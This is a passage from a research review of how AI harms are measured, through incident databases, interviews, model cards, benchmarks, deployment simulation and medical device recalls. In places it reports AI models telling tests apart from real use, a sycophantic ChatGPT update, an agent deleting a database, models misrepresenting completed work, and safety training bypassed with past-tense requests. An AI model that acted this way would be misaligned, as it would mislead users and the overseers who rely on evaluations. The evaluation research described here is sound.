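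The incident study began with 364 cases that AIAAIC had labelled as privacy issues, and the researchers kept 310. They also checked a random tenth of the unlabelled cases and found privacy risks in 11 of 69. At that rate, the cases they didn't check would include about 100 more relevant ones. All 11 involved types of risk already on their list, so the list was probably close to complete for this repository, even though the case counts weren't. Two coders agreed very closely, with an average kappa of 0.94.

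The researchers concluded that AI had created or worsened the privacy risk in 298 of the 321 incidents. They also had to add one type to Solove's list, for systems that claim to infer a person's character, emotions or sexual orientation from their face or voice.

The table compares how often the main types came up in the two studies.

| Type of privacy harm | Practitioners (of 35) | Incidents (of 321) |
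|---|---|---|
| Insecurity: leaks and unauthorised access | 14 (40%) | 17 (5%) |
| Identification: linking data to a person | 10 (29%) | 124 (39%) |
| Exclusion: no notice or control over one's data | 4 (11%) | 149 (46%) |
| Surveillance: watching or recording people | 3 (9%) | 150 (47%) |
| Secondary use: reusing data without consent | 2 (6%) | 39 (12%) |
| Intrusion: disturbing someone's solitude | None listed | 160 (50%) |

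Practitioners mostly thought of privacy as preventing data leaks, but the incidents mostly involved systems that watched or identified people, often by design. A developer who checks only for leaks could approve a classroom camera that scores every pupil's attention, as long as the recordings were stored securely.

The figures overstate the contrast, though. The interviewers asked how participants defined privacy for a product they had worked on, such as a recommender system or a chatbot. Someone who works on clothing recommendations has little reason to mention police cameras in Xinjiang, which appear among the incidents. The interviewers also deliberately gave no examples of AI-specific harms, so the 3 out of 35 are those who brought up surveillance unprompted, and more would surely have recognised it on a list.

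The two studies are most useful together when the interviews suggest how an incident could happen. In one incident, the company Clarifai used photos from the dating site OkCupid to build a service that guessed people's age, sex and race. A data scientist in the interview study said his team rarely discussed privacy because most of its work derived from earlier work. That habit would let a team reuse old data for a new purpose without anyone asking about consent. His answer can't explain the OkCupid case, though, because he isn't known to have worked on it.

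Both studies are now somewhat dated, since the incidents end in August 2023 and few of the products were AI agents. Later researchers have built on them. Li and colleagues took the privacy categories for their study of generative AI incidents from Lee and colleagues' list. In *We are not Future-ready*, Klymenko, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2025) interviewed AI developers in Europe. To address the problem of prompting, they asked participants to describe privacy risks in their own words before showing them the researchers' categories. Readers can therefore distinguish the risks developers think of themselves from those they only accept when shown.

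*What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) mainly studied how people perceive harms from the use of personal data, but it also drew on incidents. The researchers applied their harm categories to 36 education and employment incidents from the AI Incident Database, and gave 12 of them the privacy label. They did this to show that the categories fit real events, so the 36 cases provide little evidence of how common each harm is.

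### What developers write in model cards

Developers also record their concerns in model cards. A model card is a short document, published with a model, that describes the model's purpose, performance and limits. Rao and colleagues collected the 461,181 model cards on Hugging Face in July 2024. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and 52,983 of those sections contained only the template's placeholder text. After the researchers removed these and others without real content, 9,668 cards remained, about 2% of the total.

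GPT-4o extracted 37,401 mentions of risk from these cards and sorted them into MIT's seven risk domains. Rao and colleagues ran each classification three times and kept a label if it appeared at least twice. They also used GPT-4o to classify 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database. To represent researchers' views, they used MIT's own labels for 967 risks from 43 published frameworks.

Developers wrote mainly about discrimination and toxicity (44% of mentions, against 27% of incidents) and about system failures and limitations (37% against 24%). The other large differences were in these domains:

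| Risk domain | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of the incidents. In one case, criminals used deepfake videos to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars. Rao and colleagues conclude that developers and researchers tend to overlook malicious use, perhaps because it depends on human behaviour that is hard to predict.

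The gap is large for developers. The researchers cite no closer warning of such a scam than a note that a video model "outputs realistic faces", which could also describe a selling point. Reluctance to consider misuse may also contribute to the gap. When *Privy* (2025) tested a tool that prompts product teams to consider privacy risks, including misuse, one participant didn't like "assuming our user doing something pretty bad".

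The case against researchers is much weaker, because their share of 17% is close to the 22% for incidents. Rao and colleagues calculated a 95% confidence interval for each difference between two sources, using the Miettinen–Nurminen method, which works better than the usual test when a share is close to zero. A simpler calculation from the rounded shares gives a gap of roughly 1 to 9 percentage points between researchers and incidents, and roughly 15 to 21 between developers and incidents.

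These intervals allow for chance but not for labelling errors. MIT's coders labelled the researchers' risks, while GPT-4o labelled the incidents. When Rao and colleagues tried GPT-4o on the researchers' list, it classed as malicious use 32 risks (about 3% of the list) that the coders had placed elsewhere. Some of these choices were defensible, but if GPT-4o applied the malicious-use label as readily to the incidents, much of the five-point gap could come from the difference in labelling.

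The interval for developers is also too narrow because it treats every mention as a separate judgement. About 96% of the risk sections were exact copies of others. Someone who adapts a popular model often keeps its model card, so one person's warning about bias may be counted hundreds of times. Rao and colleagues kept the copies for this comparison, arguing that the same harm can also appear in several news reports. But the AI Incident Database counts an incident once, however many reports cover it.

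### Why mentions and incidents have different shares

These percentages wouldn't be directly comparable even if every label were correct. Suppose a developer knows exactly what can go wrong with a model and lists ten risks in its model card, one of them fraud. If the model then contributes to 100 incidents and 40 are frauds, fraud makes up 10% of the risks mentioned but 40% of the incidents, even though the developer overlooked nothing. The card could match the incidents only by repeating the fraud warning until it made up 40% of the list, which wouldn't help anyone.

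A mention of a harm in an interview, survey or risk document shows that someone thought the harm was possible, but usually not how likely or severe it would be. A harm's share of recorded incidents depends on exposure and reporting as well as on how dangerous the systems are. A good warning can also reduce the number of incidents, in which case a gap between mentions and incidents would be a sign that the warning worked.

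Percentages from interviews can also measure the share of people who raise a subject. If all 16 of Gao and colleagues' interviewees had mentioned the same eight concerns and no others, the figure for each concern would be 100% by that measure but only 12.5% as a share of all mentions. This difference is one reason malicious use can reach 31.3% among their interviewees and 4% in model cards even if the two groups of developers think alike.

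A fairer test would be to start from each incident and check whether the model's card had listed that type of harm as a risk. Allmendinger and colleagues did this with companies' securities filings. It would be harder with model cards, because news reports often don't identify the model.

### Asking about the most recent failure

Survey respondents can also report what has happened to them, which makes their answers closer to incident data. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) describes five types of failure in which an AI agent violates a user's expectations, each with a short scenario. For each type, respondents say whether they have experienced it (many times, several times, or once or twice), can imagine it in their work, or don't expect it at all. Those who have experienced it then describe the most recent case.

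This design avoids several of the problems above. The researchers know how many people they asked, so they can calculate what share have met each failure, which isn't possible with any incident database. Asking for the latest case instead of the worst one should bring in more ordinary failures. The answers still depend on what users noticed, and reading the scenario first may lead some people to count a minor annoyance as a match. The result is also a share of users, so it doesn't give the risk per task.

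The answer options also separate problems that respondents have experienced from those they only imagine. If Gao and colleagues had used these options in their survey, they could have learned how many of the developers who worried about data leaks had ever dealt with one.

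## How pre-deployment testing compares with incidents

Incident reports, interviews and surveys depend on somebody noticing a failure and telling others about it. Testers can instead run a system before its release and record what it does.

A bag of Doritos set off a false gun alert at Kenwood High School that led to a student being handcuffed, but this single incident doesn't show how often such alerts occur. A tester could show the same detector 10,000 pictures of snack bags, half of them taken at dusk, and count the false alarms without anyone being handcuffed. The tester would know the number of trials, could change the light while keeping everything else the same, and could repeat the test after each update or on a rival product.

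A controlled comparison can also identify a cause. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models' error rate rose by 10–30 percentage points, and the errors included dangerous medical advice and support for conspiracy theories. Because the researchers had changed the models' tone on purpose, they had good reason to attribute the increase to that change. A collection of incidents could show at most that some friendly chatbots had given bad advice.

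Tests can also provide early evidence of harms that nobody should wait to observe. In 2025, several companies released new models with extra safeguards because, after testing, they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

### Why a good score can mislead

The warm models scored about as well on benchmarks as the more reliable ones, so a company that checked only those scores would have seen no problem. A different test exposed the errors, but it is hard to know which tests to run.

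Bengio and colleagues explain that many benchmarks don't measure the ability they are meant to. For instance, a model can sometimes answer a multiple-choice question correctly by using a shortcut. Testers also can't anticipate everything users will try. Researchers have got around models' safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

Bengio and colleagues also cite a medical study in which models with strong benchmark results gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. They don't say how many answers were bad, and even an excellent system would probably give some bad answers in that many interactions, so this is weaker evidence than it may seem.

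Another problem is that models can often distinguish a test from real use. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts of its own work. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of standard tests, but only 5.4% of those from real conversations. Exam-style questions were one obvious clue.

GPT-5.2's written reasoning included discussion of human oversight of the model in 62% of tests for scheming and 76% of tests for cheating on tasks, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. Part of this gap probably exists because the tests put the model in situations where oversight matters. Recognising a test also doesn't prove that a model behaves differently in it.

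Even an accurate score doesn't show how often users will meet a failure. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. They found that 170 tested only risks defined in advance, 166 relied mainly or entirely on pass rates, and just 36 distinguished between more and less severe harms. They suggest combining a benchmark score with an estimate of how common each kind of request is:

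$$\text{expected failures per request} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{share of requests of that kind}$$

In one benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused 97.8% of harmful requests about self-harm and 95.1% of requests for hateful or toxic content, so its failure rate was about twice as high for hate (4.9% against 2.2%). In a public collection of chats, 0.05% of requests concerned self-harm and 0.14% concerned hate. Multiplying each failure rate by the matching share of requests gives about 1 self-harm failure and 7 hate failures per 100,000 requests of all kinds, roughly a sixfold gap. This calculation assumes that real requests are as hard to handle as those in the benchmark, which is often untrue because benchmark designers look for difficult cases.

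### What benchmark developers use instead

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people who had built safety benchmarks. None described using published benchmarks to assess deployed systems. Those in industry relied on red-teaming, user logs and user feedback, and kept changing their methods as new problems appeared.

Only one of the five regularly updated a published benchmark. He gave each dataset an estimated expiry date, because AI companies train on published prompts and models then stop failing on them. Another put a benchmark online and presented it at a conference but never learned whether anyone used it, so had little reason to maintain it. A third, who worked on mental health, found that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counted as harm. People who classify incident reports also struggle to agree on what counts as psychological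 harm.

The interviews ran from November 2025 to January 2026, and the researchers found participants through their own contacts and social media. Five people can't represent the whole field. Their choices also don't prove that benchmarks are poor predictors, since a company with millions of user logs might prefer those logs to even a good benchmark. None of the interviews included a comparison of a benchmark's scores with later failures.

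### How a sycophantic ChatGPT passed its tests

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew beforehand:

| Check before release | What it indicated |
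|---|---|
| Offline evaluations on prepared datasets | Results generally looked good, but no release test tracked sycophancy |
| A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some felt that the model was slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |

OpenAI gave good quantitative results more weight than the vague unease of a few experts and released the GPT‑4o update. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The DeepLearning.AI article *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reported users' complaints that the model had become overly obsequious. By Sunday OpenAI agreed that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's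 *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, so even a few days exposed many people to the update.

The A/B test measured whether people liked the new answers, and people often like flattery. The update also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks contributed to the problem. Training and testing therefore shared the weakness of treating users' approval as a sign of quality. Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude similarly found that users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to harm them.

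OpenAI concluded that it should have paid closer attention to its expert testers. That seems sensible, but it is a judgment made in hindsight. OpenAI doesn't say how often the testers had also felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine, so we can't tell how far to trust their unease.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates. A sycophancy test should help prevent another sycophancy failure. The other changes matter more for problems that nobody has yet thought to measure, but it's much harder to check whether those changes work.

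### Would tests have caught the harms to children?

Jiao and colleagues make a broader case against relying on tests of models. They grouped the failure modes in their 1,331 incidents involving children into four families:

| Family of failure | Incidents | Share | Most common modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment, including organisational and human failures | 779 | 59% | Violating the norms of the context (398); breaking rules or regulations (227) |
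| Misuse | 297 | 22% | Malicious use (228) |
| Model behaviour | 196 | 15% | Poor robustness or reliability (128); hallucination (47) |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% | Leaks of private information |

Some researchers who studied documented AI incidents conclude that a model can "pass every benchmark and still cause severe harm" if someone deploys it badly or misuses it. This is surely possible, but they did not benchmark the systems involved or collect earlier test results. Some of these systems may have passed every test, while others may have failed one or never been tested.

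The families also don't reliably show which failures a test could have caught. In 2023 Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, discussed inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Jiao and colleagues classify this as a violation of contextual norms rather than a defect in the model. But the *Washington Post* article they cite reported the results of tests, and Snap could have run similar ones before release.

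Other cases are harder to test for. A 14-year-old boy died by suicide after months of conversation with a Character.AI persona. Jiao and colleagues point out that such a conversation can do harm even if every reply would pass a safety check. Testers can simulate longer conversations, as Transluce did, but imitating a months-long relationship is much more difficult.

Testing the model would not have helped with some incidents. In 2023 US regulators took action against Amazon for keeping children's Alexa recordings after parents had asked it to delete them. An audit of Amazon's data storage might have found this, but questioning Alexa would not have. In Almendralejo, Spain, students used an app to make fake nude pictures of their classmates. The app was meant to make such pictures, so a test would only have confirmed that it worked as intended.

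The counts are tentative because coders' agreement on failure modes was only 0.67. Coders had the most trouble telling violated norms from broken rules, and improper use from malicious use. But both labels in each pair belong to the same family, so confusing them would not change the family totals.

The boundary between deployment and misuse is more worrying. Of the 447 incidents that involved sexualisation or sexual exploitation, coders attributed 138 to violated norms and 100 to malicious use. If many of the 138 involved someone deliberately making abusive images, those incidents arguably belong under misuse. Moving them would shrink the deployment total but leave the number of model failures at 196.

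Testing models alone would probably miss many harms to children, but the study doesn't show how many. To find out, researchers would need pre-release test results for systems that later had incidents and for similar systems that did not.

### Turning incidents into tests

Incidents can at least suggest what to test. OpenAI, for example, added sycophancy tests in response to an incident, and researchers can use an incident database to choose tests more systematically.

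Kong (2026), in *Child Safety in Generative AI*, listed risks to children from five guides by the American Psychological Association and two child-safety organisations, then searched the AIID and AIAAIC for incidents that the guides had missed. The search returned about 250 incidents, of which 90 were relevant, and most of these fitted categories already in the guides.

This result bears on a worry behind *RealHarm* (2025), Le Jeune and colleagues' collection of real failures of language-model applications. Kong describes this as a worry that risk lists derived from theory or regulation overlook what goes wrong in deployed systems. Kong's experts seem to have overlooked little. But the final list has only six categories, including "harmful content" and "mental health", and categories that broad can cover almost any incident. An incident can still add useful detail to an existing category.

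Kong used education incidents to test safety filters. Thirteen incidents described a person interacting with an AI system, and Kong gave their titles and descriptions to Mistral-7B, a small language model. The model wrote five harmful requests for each incident, such as asking for a way to cheat on a maths test. Kong mixed these 65 unsafe prompts with 65 safe ones and gave them to three versions of Llama Guard, a filter that labels prompts as safe or unsafe. The filters caught only 48–51% of the unsafe prompts.

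Much of this apparent failure could come from different definitions of "unsafe". Of the 65 prompts, 37 concerned cheating or other academic dishonesty, and each filter missed about 32 to 34 prompts. Those 37 could account for every miss, though Kong doesn't break down the misses by category. All three filters passed a request to find the answers to some science questions before an exam. A teacher might call that unsafe, but someone who designed a filter to stop violence and abuse might not. Kong acknowledges that the definition is vague and recommends involving educators. Having teachers label the prompts and reporting the misses by category would show how much of the problem remains.

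The prompts may also differ from what the students in the incidents typed. Kong told Mistral-7B to show harmful intent and to avoid innocent requests such as "solve this problem". But a student who is cheating could paste in the exam question, and a filter with access only to the prompt could not reliably distinguish that from a request for help with homework.

The sample is also small. Five variations on one incident are not independent cases, so the test covers 13 situations, most of them about cheating. The test can reveal a gap worth investigating, but the 48–51% figure is not an estimate of how often these filters fail in schools.

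### Forecasting failures before a release

The most direct way to find out whether tests predict failures is to forecast them before a release and check the forecast afterwards. Williams and colleagues did this at OpenAI with a method they call deployment simulation. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then labelled any misbehaviour in the replies. After the release, the researchers applied the same labels to real conversations with the new model.

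OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" is a set of tests built from requests that had made earlier models misbehave. Across three releases, the real rate of some kind of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts did so in 7.

Three of the six wrong predictions from Challenging Prompts concerned extremism, where the tests had found no failures in either the old or the new model and so predicted no change. Without those three, the tests were right in 7 of 10 cases rather than 7 of 13, but a test that never finds a failure isn't much use for forecasting.

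Predicting the rates themselves was harder. For GPT-5.4, the simulation's estimates were closer than those from Challenging Prompts in 6 of 9 categories, but they did not clearly beat the simple forecast that the new model would misbehave as often as the previous one. They were closer than that forecast in 11 of 20 categories, and in 8 of the 11 where the rate changed substantially.

The largest error was in predicting how often GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was about 21 times as high. The researchers traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real ChatGPT. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the real environment, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5.

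The researchers registered their first predictions for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new predictions on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. Registering predictions before seeing the results protects against adjusting them to fit, but the main figures use the April forecasts, so they are not strictly pre-release predictions. The original March forecasts beat Challenging Prompts in 7 of 9 categories, by a margin that could easily be chance (p = 0.13).

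GPT-5 Thinking labelled both the simulated replies and the real ones. If it failed to detect some kind of deception, those cases would be missing from both counts, and the forecast would still look accurate.

Outsiders can't copy this method exactly because companies keep their users' conversations private. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, therefore tried it with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. They had five OpenAI models write new replies to about 100,000 of these conversations, then used the rates of misbehaviour in the replies to predict the rates in real use. The predictions were within a factor of 11 of the real rate 95% of the time. This is accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones, but not to decide whether a new model is twice as safe as the last.

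For the six kinds of misbehaviour most relevant to agents, such as misrepresenting completed work or lying about tools, the prediction errors were about 37 times as large as for the other kinds. Old chats contain few long tasks that use tools, so they offer little help in predicting incidents like Replit's agent deleting a database.

A sample of conversations can miss rare failures, so they need a different approach. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each test request would produce a particular bad behaviour, such as helping with dangerous chemistry. The highest probability grew predictably as they added more requests. They extended this trend to forecast failures for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested.

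A failure can be rare because few people make the request that triggers it, or because the model only occasionally answers a common request badly. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) lists recent methods for both situations. Most red-teaming is instead meant to provoke a failure. It can prove that a failure is possible, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary users will encounter it.

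These methods all forecast what a model will produce, but not how many people will act on a bad answer or how many of the resulting harms will reach an incident database.

### Medical devices without clinical studies

AI medical devices are a rare case where testing can be compared with what happened later, because US regulators publish records of both. Most of these devices reach the market through a route called 510(k), which does not require a company to test them on patients first. If problems appear, the manufacturer may recall the device, which can mean either correcting it or removing it from use.

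*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices to recall records in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%) a total of 182 times. Of the 182 recalls, 109 were due to errors in diagnosis or measurement, and 79 happened within a year of the device's clearance.

The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation as for other devices (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for medical specialty, clearance period and whether the manufacturer was publicly traded. The difference by company type was larger, with odds 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies as for those from other companies.

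Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices with a different method and found a similar pattern in the raw numbers:

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The difference shrank after adjustment for other features of the devices. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, the estimated chance of recall within a year was 3.7% with a clinical study and 4.9% without one. The ranges around these estimates overlap almost completely. Devices with missing information had a recall rate 1.39 times that of devices with a study, but the plausible range, 0.84 to 3.52, includes no difference.

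One reason for the smaller difference is that devices combining software with hardware were recalled far more often than software alone (12.1% against 2.1%). Another may be that Ren and colleagues also adjusted for problems reported after release. If skipping a clinical study leads to more problems, and those problems lead to recalls, this adjustment hides part of the harm of skipping the study. Only 43 devices were recalled, which is too few to determine how large the true effect is.

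Neither study shows that more testing would have prevented recalls. A company that skips a clinical study may also be careless in other ways, and some companies may have run studies that the public documents don't mention. Recalls also don't measure harm directly, since a conscientious manufacturer may recall a device before it hurts anyone and a less careful one may leave a faulty device in use. Both studies compare devices only by whether a clinical study existed, so they can't show whether devices with better test results failed less often.
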